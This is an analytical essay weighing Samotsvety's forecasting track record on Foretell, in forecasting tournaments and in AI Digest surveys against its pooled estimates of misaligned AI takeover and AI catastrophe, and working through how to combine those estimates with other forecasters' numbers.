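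CSET compared the crowd's forecasts with projections of each metric's historical trend. For US-China trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, the crowd's average forecast was $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. To put different metrics on one scale, CSET divided each miss by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. That width was $151 billion for trade, so the crowd missed by 0.3 and the projection by 0.5. Across all 16 metrics, the average miss was 0.28 for the crowd and 0.54 for the projections. Some questions stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer, though this made no real difference in the cases CSET checked.

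Seven of the 16 metrics were about AI, and the crowd did well on those. Its average miss was about 0.2, compared with 0.3 on the other nine, and it was almost exactly right about AI papers and machine-learning jobs. It did much worse on the visa question, where the Chinese share fell about twice as far below the trend as the crowd expected.

### Counting the questions

Four other lists help show which questions were on the platform around Samotsvety's two winning seasons. Three come from the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive and show Eli Lifland's and Misha Yagudin's scored questions. The fourth is Samotsvety co-founder Nuño Sempere's snapshot of 42 questions open on Foretell in the second half of 2021. The lists overlap, so adding up the rows would count some questions twice.

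| List | Questions | Mention AI or machine learning | Ask about attacks between countries | Ask about a period of more than a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's resolved metrics | 16 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Lifland, 2020 season | 20 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Yagudin, September 2020 to October 2021 | 20 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Lifland, January and February 2022 | 20 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Open questions, second half of 2021 | 42 | 4 | 3 | At least 16 |

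None of these questions was about what AI systems would be able to do. The closest to a question about danger was whether the US military would acknowledge within a year that it had used an autonomous drone to identify and attack a person. The answer depended at least as much on military policy and secrecy as on the technology.

INFER's AI questions in 2022 were similar. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, one of INFER's strategic questions was which countries would lead AI in the coming decade, and the short-term questions about it covered patents, publications and demand for AI skills. A few later questions were closer to AI capabilities. INFER asked whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 in 2023, and in 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a Chinese language model would reach the top three on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. But Samotsvety says it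 had already reduced its participation in INFER in 2022.

Fourteen of the open questions in 2021 asked how something would change "over the next three years", but the platform divided them into shorter periods and scored each one separately. By February 2022, Lifland already had a RAND Forecasting Initiative score for the second half of 2021 on a three-year question about big technology companies' revenue. Forecasts for later periods did extend further ahead, but a score that averages early and late forecasts doesn't show how accurate somebody was three years out.

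### Why questions about attacks barely counted

Seven questions on Yagudin's list were about Chinese military action. Together they gave him a lead of only 0.024 in the RAND Forecasting Initiative figures, less than a quarter of what he gained from one question about funding for facial recognition companies. INFER later ran monthly questions on whether Russia would test or use a nuclear weapon. On one of them, a forecaster's score in the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive differed from the typical score by less than 0.0001.

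The Brier score is to blame for some of this. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening and a forecaster says 0.01%, understating the danger by a factor of 100. On Foretell's 0-to-2 scale, the mistake adds only

2 × (0.01 − 0.0001)² ≈ 0.0002

to the forecaster's expected score. Lifland's average lead per question in early 2022 was about 300 times as large. A team could be badly wrong about rare disasters and still win the season easily.

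### Results on the AI statistics

Lifland's two lists include 12 questions that mention AI or machine learning. He beat the typical participant by an average of 0.034 on these and 0.040 on the other 28, so he seems to have been about as good at forecasting AI statistics as the other topics on the lists.

That result depends on two questions from 2021, one about machine-learning job postings and one about how much news coverage of AI would concern privacy and security. His combined lead on those two was 0.412, slightly more than his total for all 12. He was about level with the typical participant across the other ten, and worse on the number of AI papers in the second half of 2021. Yagudin had a total lead of 0.050 on his three AI questions, mostly from forecasting Defense Department contracts. These results are respectable, but they would be weak evidence of special skill even at forecasting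 AI statistics.

### The existential-risk tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a better test of forecasting AI capabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. They made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade each other.

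By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
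| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. On all four questions, the experts gave at least twice as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did.

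Domain experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology as well as in AI, but their climate forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps experts did better on AI simply because they are more optimistic about technology in general. If so, their AI results are not a good reason to trust them over superforecasters about AI.

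Forecasters usually do well to expect little change. Individual participants were no more accurate than an algorithm that predicted no change, or another that extended the current trend. On AI, however, expecting little change led to poor forecasts. Samotsvety could have the same problem, because its members also start from base rates, which can be misleading when a technology is improving unusually fast.

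Four questions are a small sample, however, and they aren't independent. Fast progress in language models pushed all four results in the same direction, so a slowdown after 2022 would probably have made the superforecasters look better on every question. Some members of Samotsvety also follow AI much more closely than a typical superforecaster does, and they might have done better.

### Did accurate forecasters agree about long-term risks?

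In the same study, the Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants' accuracy on the 38 questions correlated with their estimates of various risks by 2100. If the most accurate people had mostly given high estimates, or mostly low ones, that would have been a reason to move toward their estimates. The correlations were close to zero for all the risks examined, and none was statistically significant.

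This finding is limited because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. The researchers could compare people's short-range accuracy with their opinions about the long run, but not with their long-range accuracy. The better short-range forecasters could still turn out to be better at long-range questions too. In 2025, though, a reader couldn't have learned whether to worry more or less by picking out the most accurate participants.

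The result makes a strong relationship unlikely. If all 169 people were in the comparison, a correlation of about 0.15 would have been statistically significant. A weaker link could easily have been missed, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of someone's accuracy, and random measurement error makes correlations look weaker. Most of the questions were also about subjects other than AI, so the comparison may have missed a link between forecasting AI well and having particular views about its dangers.

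### Scored forecasts of AI progress

An annual survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, is the obvious place to look for Samotsvety members' results on AI, but readers can't use it to check Lifland, the group's best-known AI forecaster. His score in the 2025 survey isn't public. He decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That was a sensible way to deal with a conflict of interest.

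Three of Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, did share their results. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413 people, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo was 8th among the 138 people who forecast before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Later entrants had an advantage because o3 had already raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. These ranks are weak evidence about Lifland's own forecasts, and even weaker evidence about those of the other Samotsvety members.

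The survey does show what a group that follows AI closely can do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
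| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were roughly right about benchmarks, although they underestimated progress on Cybench. They were much further off on revenue and public concern. Their benchmark forecasts look much better than the superforecasters' forecasts from 2022, but covered about one year instead of two or three. Most respondents also expected very capable AI within about 15 years, and would have looked worse if progress had slowed.

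Three of the survey's questions were closer to AI danger. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for cybersecurity, model autonomy, and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The median forecasts were 60%, 65% and 30%, and OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three. Their average Brier score was 0.26 on the 0-to-1 scale, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions can't establish much, but I wouldn't assume that people who forecast benchmarks well are equally good at forecasting risks.

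Epoch also compared people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with people who expected this later. Both groups were about equally accurate on short-range AI questions, so even that accuracy didn't help settle who was right about the longer run.

The AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, with entries closing on 25 January. Nobody can calculate final scores until the year is over.

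In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts on Metaculus with a wider range of time spans, from six months to more than six years. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clearly resolved by June 2023, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). An earlier analysis of 64 AI questions had found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting faster progress than occurred. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected slower progress than occurred, so readers can't correct every AI forecast by adjusting it in the same direction.

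### Forecasts over 25 years

The best evidence on much longer-range forecasts comes from politics. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and predictions from 1997 about which borders would change. Participants forecast 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last questions resolved in 2022.

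The average Brier scores across the three time spans, on the 0-to-1 scale, were:

| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation had 40% lower error than the others, but specialists in border disputes had no advantage. Errors grew as people forecast further ahead, 2.5 times as fast on borders as on proliferation. Expert knowledge seems to help with long-range forecasts only in some fields, and it's hard to tell in advance whether AI risk is one of them.

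The generalists' results on borders are more encouraging for Samotsvety. Averaged over the three time spans, the generalists beat a formula that gave every case the true frequency of border changes, a figure nobody could have known in 1997. Pooling forecasts helped most at 25 years, which is a reason to publish a team's combined estimate for 2100.

The study was very small, though, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues picked slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and describe the result as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They also didn't select the generalists for accuracy on short-range questions, so we can't learn from the study whether forecasters with a winning record like Samotsvety's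 would stay accurate over 25 years.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. Proliferation specialists gave an 11% chance within 25 years, while the others gave 18%. No war happened, so the specialists got better scores. If one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the others. For the full century to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same estimates (40% and 42%), so knowing which group had scored better so far would barely have changed anybody's estimate.

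Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes. It gives forecasters a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability they gave to what actually happened. If a disaster strikes, people who had said 1% and 0.01% get nearly identical Brier scores of 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. This gives forecasters a much stronger reason to take small chances of disaster seriously. We still can't use the score to judge who is right until the disaster has happened or failed to happen.

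### What might carry over

The argument for trusting a good record on a new subject is that many forecasting habits are general. People can start from base rates, update on new evidence and pool separate estimates whether the question is about visas or AI. In the existential-risk tournament, superforecasters did far better than educated members of the public, and at least some of that ability probably carries over to AI risk.

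Some general skills may even matter more over long periods. An independent 1% risk each year adds up to

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

over a century, but people tend to raise their estimates too little as the period gets longer. The proliferation specialists in Tetlock and colleagues' study came closest to the right arithmetic, and they were also the more accurate forecasters on that subject. Someone who handles this well has an advantage on any question about 2100.

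However, Foretell's users typically learned within months whether they had been wrong, which forecasters of an AI takeover can't do. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to such risks because feedback is slow and it is hard to find short-term questions that stand in for the long-term outcome. If they are right about the difficulty of finding such questions, we might expect the near-zero correlations seen in the 2022 tournament.

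The habits are also harder to apply to AI. There are years of data on visas and trade, but no past AI takeovers to calculate a base rate from. Forecasters have to choose a comparison, such as earlier technologies or conflicts between more and less powerful groups, and these give very different answers. Practice on questions with plenty of data may not make forecasters better at choosing a comparison.

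I think general forecasting skill probably carries over fairly well to questions such as next year's benchmark scores, if the forecasters keep up with AI. The evidence is much weaker for questions about whether advanced AI will be dangerous. The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030 and should help show whether accuracy lasts over five to eight years. On one of those questions, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

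## Deciding how much weight the AI estimates earn

### What the group estimated

In September 2022 a reader asked Eli Lifland whether Samotsvety had forecasts of AI takeover, and the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, separately asked the group for forecasts about advanced AI. Lifland surveyed eleven members and published their pooled answers in *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*. Because people might suspect in-group bias, he also separately pooled the answers of the five members who hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining.

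| Question | All eleven | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if somebody develops AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

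The takeover question was "What's your probability of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe?" APS stands for "advanced, planning, strategically aware", a term from the Carlsmith report that the group had studied. Forecasters had to assume that no nuclear war or similar disaster would strike before people built such systems. Without that assumption, the number would be a bit lower.

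The 38% is easier to misread because it applies only if AGI (artificial general intelligence) arrives by 2070, and it covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, not only takeovers by misaligned systems. An existential catastrophe means extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's future. The FTX Foundation defined AGI roughly as AI that transforms the world as much as cheap, complete substitutes for human labor would. If the 38% held for AGI arriving at any time up to 2100, multiplying it by the 73% chance of AGI by then would give 28%. That is close to 25%, so the two headline answers are roughly consistent.

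To pool the forecasts, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answer to each question and took the *geometric mean of the odds* of the rest. A probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 25% is odds of 1 to 3. With *n* forecasts left, the pooled odds are

(odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/*n*)

and dividing that number by one plus itself turns it back into a probability. When most forecasts are well below 50%, the result is usually lower than a plain average.

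Dropping the most extreme forecasts raised the group's nuclear estimate about eightfold but had little effect on its AI takeover estimate. Including the 3% and 91.5% forecasts would move the takeover estimate from 25% to about 27%.

The five-person figures are less reliable. Lifland wrote that he dropped the extremes "in each case", so the 14% presumably comes from only three people. If 14% still fairly summarizes all five, the other six must have averaged around 40%.

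The five gave transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) a slightly higher chance than the full panel did, but takeover only about half the panel's chance. Dividing the takeover figure by the transformative-AI figure gives a rough chance that such AI leads to a takeover, which is 31% for the full panel and 16% for the five. So the disagreement is about how dangerous the technology would be, and nobody on the panel has a scored forecasting record on that question.

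### Later estimates

The group met again on 21 January 2023, after researchers at Epoch AI asked for an update on when AGI would arrive. Samotsvety (2023) gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 50% by 2041, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Four months earlier, the group had given it only 32% by late 2042. Members described their old forecasts as "a bit lower", which understates the change, although the definition of AGI had changed too. It now meant a system that could pass a Turing test in which the judges did their best to unmask it. The update did not include a new estimate for AI takeover.

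In October 2024, seven Samotsvety members estimated how likely various disasters were to directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. Six gave estimates for AI, of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety (2024) pooled these to 9.7%, rounded to 10% in the summary. The team didn't drop the highest and lowest estimates this time. Dropping them would have given 11%, and a plain average of all six would have given 17%.

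This 10% appears to be the group's latest pooled estimate of an AI catastrophe. It isn't directly comparable with the earlier 25%, because the deadline is 2034 instead of 2100 and a million deaths is a far smaller disaster than losing control of the world. The panel also changed, with only four of the seven forecasters (Lifland, Nuño Sempere, Tolga Bilge and Jonathan Mann) returning from 2022.

The members also counted different things. One gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived, and a 20% chance if it didn't:

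0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

This is presumably the person who answered 40%, and their total includes wars fought with AI. Another member said their estimate swings between 0.2% and 20%, and joked about polling themselves and taking the geometric mean. The geometric mean of those two figures is 2%, which is also one of the six answers.

Sempere wrote up the exercise partly because it was relevant to Sentinel, which recruits from among Samotsvety's top forecasters. In a reply under the forum version, *how likely are various precursors of existential risk*, a commenter, probably Sempere, called the exercise "pretty casual" in some ways and said it was easy to imagine putting in ten or a hundred times the effort.

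All these estimates are old by the standards of the field. In 2022, Lifland was on a panel that gave AGI less than a one-in-three chance of arriving within 20 years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI good enough to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Nobody knows what the same eleven people would say about takeover now, so anyone who defers to the 25% is relying on views they held before ChatGPT was released.

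### The case for leaning on the estimate

Lifland has ranked whose forecasts of AI risk he would defer to, and he puts Samotsvety's pooled forecasts second. He puts individuals with great judgment who have spent a huge amount of time on forecasting AI risk first, such as Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. A pool of superforecasters comes third. AI specialists who have good judgment but haven't spent much time on the question come fourth, although he is least sure where to put them. He gives little weight to anything else.

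His case for the group rests on its accuracy and the weeks it spent on Carlsmith's report. He guessed that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting AI on Metaculus had done as much work, since the site encourages quick forecasts on many questions and lets anyone take part. He thinks most AI researchers have incoherent views about the risk because they don't see forecasting it as their job. In one survey, for example, they gave very different dates for human-level machine intelligence and for the full automation of labor.

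Many of the people who have thought longest about AI risk chose the subject because it worried them, and most people with excellent forecasting records haven't thought about it for long. Samotsvety tried to combine a good forecasting record with serious study of AI risk, and few other groups seem to have done the same.

Researchers at Epoch AI seem to have agreed. In their review of transformative AI forecasts, they rated Samotsvety's the best of those based on judgment, though they didn't necessarily endorse its conclusions. They were rating the group's forecast of when AGI would arrive, not its takeover estimate. Samotsvety also called them "our colleagues", so they weren't complete outsiders.

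Lifland warned readers not to overestimate the precision of the figures and wrote under the post, "Take them as a few data points among many." His own forecast for takeover by 2100 was 35%, but he could see it ending up anywhere from 10% to 90% after more thought. Carlsmith wrote in his report that his central estimate for 2070 moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and he later raised it to above 10%. So a reader who went by the top of Lifland's ranking wouldn't necessarily arrive at 25%.

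### The case for leaning on it less

The panel never published the reasons for its 25% estimate because members didn't have time to write them up, so AI experts can't check the reasoning for mistakes. J. Peter Scoblic could find the mistakes in Samotsvety's nuclear forecast because the group had explained it step by step.

Some of the best doubts come from inside the group. Sempere, whose Foretell results were about as good as Lifland's, has written at length about why very high estimates of AI risk make him uneasy. He thought a 70% or 80% chance of catastrophe within our lifetimes was probably wrong, and put his own estimate at around 10%.

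His main worry is that people hear more arguments for AI catastrophe than against it. A small, intelligent community has spent years working out why AI might be catastrophic, and no community has put the same effort into why it might not be. People who find the idea silly usually work on something else. One of his teammates compared this with Christian apologetics. There are many more full-time apologists than full-time anti-apologists, so a fair-minded reader who weighs the available arguments may conclude that the apologists are winning, whether or not they are right.

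If this is a problem, it affects Samotsvety's estimate directly, because members prepared by studying a long report from someone who took the risk seriously and had no equally long report from a skeptic.

Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning that depend on imprecise concepts. Much of the early work on AI risk was about imagined systems quite unlike today's, and he isn't sure which of the old worries still apply. He accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous, but that doesn't establish when the danger would begin, or whether people would see milder versions first and learn to deal with them.

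His last concern comes from noticing that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI. He thinks leaving their normal surroundings makes people more receptive to unusual beliefs, true or false.

Several readers disagreed with Sempere. One argued that the field is old enough for people to have found most of the important considerations on both sides, so extra effort on one side now matters much less than it would have at the start. This reader also thought that social pressure in the wider world pushes harder in the opposite direction, because a machine uprising sounds like science fiction. Another reader had already discounted the experts for reasons like Sempere's and ended up near 5%. Someone else asked why it was 5% and not 0.1%, and suggested that people say 5% when they mean they can't rule something out.

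Sempere's doubts support an estimate below 25%, but they don't justify dismissing the risk, because even his 10% would make AI one of the greatest dangers of the century. In January 2023, members of the group said they had spent time considering how much to worry about his main concern, selection effects in the arguments they heard, and their AGI forecasts still went up.

Other forecasters give much lower numbers than Samotsvety. A commenter under Lifland's post pointed to a Metaculus estimate of 2% to 2.5%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended a month after the Samotsvety survey, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median domain expert gave 12%. For human extinction from AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. Takeover is a broader event, since an AI could seize control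 without killing a tenth of humanity, but that difference probably doesn't explain a gap of more than tenfold.

Some of the gap comes from different expectations about timing, but most of it seems to come from different views about what AGI would do once it existed. The superforecasters, using nearly the same definition of AGI as the FTX Foundation, gave it a 13% chance by 2070, while Samotsvety gave it 32% by 2042. When the superforecasters were told to assume AGI or transformative AI by 2070, their extinction estimate rose a little over fourfold, presumably to around 2%. Samotsvety's estimate on a similar assumption was 38%, though it covered any existential catastrophe, not just extinction.

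More recent estimates still disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) notes that such forecasts "vary wildly", from experts' 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 to the 25% chance of extinction within a few decades given by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The range is so wide that people can easily pick a forecaster who already agrees with them.

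### Whose record is it, and what can it rule out?

The first thing to consider in choosing a weight is who earned the record. Three people won on Foretell, while eleven made the AI estimate. This difference may not matter much, because two of the three winners have published their own numbers, and pooling Lifland's 35% with Sempere's 10% gives about 20%, not far from the panel's 25%. Sempere seems to have had 2070 in mind, so his figure for 2100 might be higher. The answer from the third winner, Misha Yagudin, isn't public.

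Flaws in the scoring and differences in activity make it uncertain how much of the winning margin was skill, but repeated wins and the 98th-percentile result in Scott Alexander's contest are good evidence that the group is accurate. The remaining question is what an accurate record tells us about a forecast of 25%.

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening and a team says 25%. On the 0-to-1 scale, the mistake adds (0.25 − 0.01)² = 0.0576 to its expected Brier score. If the team says 3% instead, the mistake adds only 0.0004. The table shows how many questions of the same kind it would take to distinguish each mistake from bad luck:

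| True chance | Forecast | Average cost per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 0.0576 | A handful |
| 1% | 3% | 0.0004 | About 400 |
| 10% | 25% | 0.0225 | About 65 |
| 14% | 25% | 0.0121 | About 160 |

(The last column is 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the true chance and *d* is the size of the mistake. This is the point where the average cost reaches two standard errors, if the questions are independent.)

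A team that gave a 25% probability to events with a 1% chance would have worsened its score by 0.115 per question on Foretell's doubled scale, around twice the founders' lead. A team that did this regularly could hardly have won. The record is therefore good evidence that the founders don't grossly overstate risks on familiar subjects.

However, the record provides very little evidence of accuracy on small probabilities. A team that says 3% when the true probability is 1% overstates the risk threefold, but detecting that error would take about 400 questions, and the platform scored only 298 in its entire history. Even distinguishing 14% from 25%, the panel's two figures for takeover, would take more questions than any member is known to have answered on the platform.

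### Does the skill carry over?

The table also assumes that a team forecasts AI takeover as well as it forecasts trade or visas, and there is little evidence either way. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of the persuasion tournament, found only limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, to long-range questions or to events unlike those of the past. The question of an AI takeover by 2100 falls into all three categories. Samotsvety acknowledged the same limitation in 2023, writing that its record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months.

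The superforecasters' low estimates have since become less persuasive. They again underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did over the past 18 months, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Samotsvety expected faster progress than they did, which makes its forecasting look better. But Samotsvety and the superforecasters disagree mostly about how dangerous AI is, and fast progress hasn't shown who is right about that.

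Questions about smaller disasters could eventually supply the missing evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a mid-2026 survey on whether AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. If it does happen, both groups put the chance of it happening by 2031 at one in four. A few dozen questions like this, with shorter deadlines, would show which forecasters are good at judging AI's dangers.

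### Do proven forecasters agree, and did they think independently?

Samotsvety's members gave very different forecasts for AI takeover, which suggests that a good forecasting record isn't enough to get this question right. Their forecasts ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so the highest odds were about 350 times the lowest. For AGI within 20 years, the highest odds were 21 times the lowest. By January 2023, all eight forecasts for AGI by 2030 were between 20% and 40%.

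The members disagreed enormously about danger, though they roughly agreed about timing. At least one strong forecaster must have judged the danger very badly, and their scores don't show who. Lifland thought wide ranges were normal for questions this hard, because forecasters often have deep differences in intuition that discussion doesn't resolve. A narrow range would have worried him more, because it might have meant that members were copying each other.

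A wide range of estimates doesn't prove that the forecasters' mistakes were independent. If a one-sided set of arguments doubled everyone's odds, the ratio of the highest odds to the lowest would stay the same, but the pooled estimate would be too high.

Pooling can't cancel errors that members share. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of *r*, then *n* members are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

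independent forecasters. Nobody has measured *r* for this panel. If it were 0.2, the eleven members would be worth 3.7 independent forecasters, and if it were 0.5, they would be worth only 1.8.

The higher figure for *r* is quite plausible. On Foretell, the founders researched each question separately before they talked. For the AI estimate, members had read the same report and discussed it for weeks before Lifland sent out his survey. Lifland had expected a lot of skepticism in those meetings and was surprised that almost everyone seemed to give at least a 5% chance to AI disempowering humanity by 2070. This shifted his own view somewhat. But because the members had studied the question together, their agreement was weaker evidence than it probably seemed at the time.

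### Turning this into a number

Imagine a second group that is just as careful as Samotsvety, has an equally good record and gives takeover a 1% chance. A reader can combine the two with a weighted version of the geometric mean of odds. If *w* is the weight on Samotsvety, the logarithm of the combined odds is

*w* × ln(0.25/0.75) + (1 − *w*) × ln(0.01/0.99)

Here are the results, with a plain weighted average for comparison:

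| Weight on Samotsvety | Using its 25% | Using the five members' 14% | Plain average, using 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 7% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 13% |
| 75% | 12% | 7.5% | 19% |

Raising the weight from 25% to 75% makes the answer five times higher. Using the five members' estimate of 14% instead of the full panel's 25% makes less difference, especially at low weights.

The choice of averaging method also changes the answer by a factor of more than two. If the reader thinks one group's probability is right but has no idea which, the plain average is correct and the answer is 13%. The geometric mean makes more sense if the two groups are making different errors about the same evidence. The second case seems closer to the truth here, but that is a judgment call.

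How much weight to give the estimates is also largely a judgment call. We know who was on the panel and how much they disagreed, and we have decent evidence that the group is skilled on ordinary questions. But nobody has measured whether that skill carries over to questions about AI danger or how independent the eleven forecasts were. Different assumptions about those two unknowns could justify almost any row of the table.

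Equal weights are a reasonable starting point, because the imaginary group is just as proven and its record presumably has the same trouble carrying over. A reader who worries about Samotsvety's ties to effective altruism could use the 14% or lower the weight, but doing both would count the same worry twice. This gives about 4% to 5%.

Real comparison groups give higher answers. Combining Samotsvety's 25% equally with the tournament superforecasters' 2.13% gives 8%. For a reader who expects AI to advance quickly, the best comparison is probably the 2026 expert panel. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's median member gives a 10% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, if AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Combining that equally with Samotsvety's 38%, which also assumes that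 powerful AI arrives, gives 21%. These comparisons are rough because the groups were forecasting different disasters.
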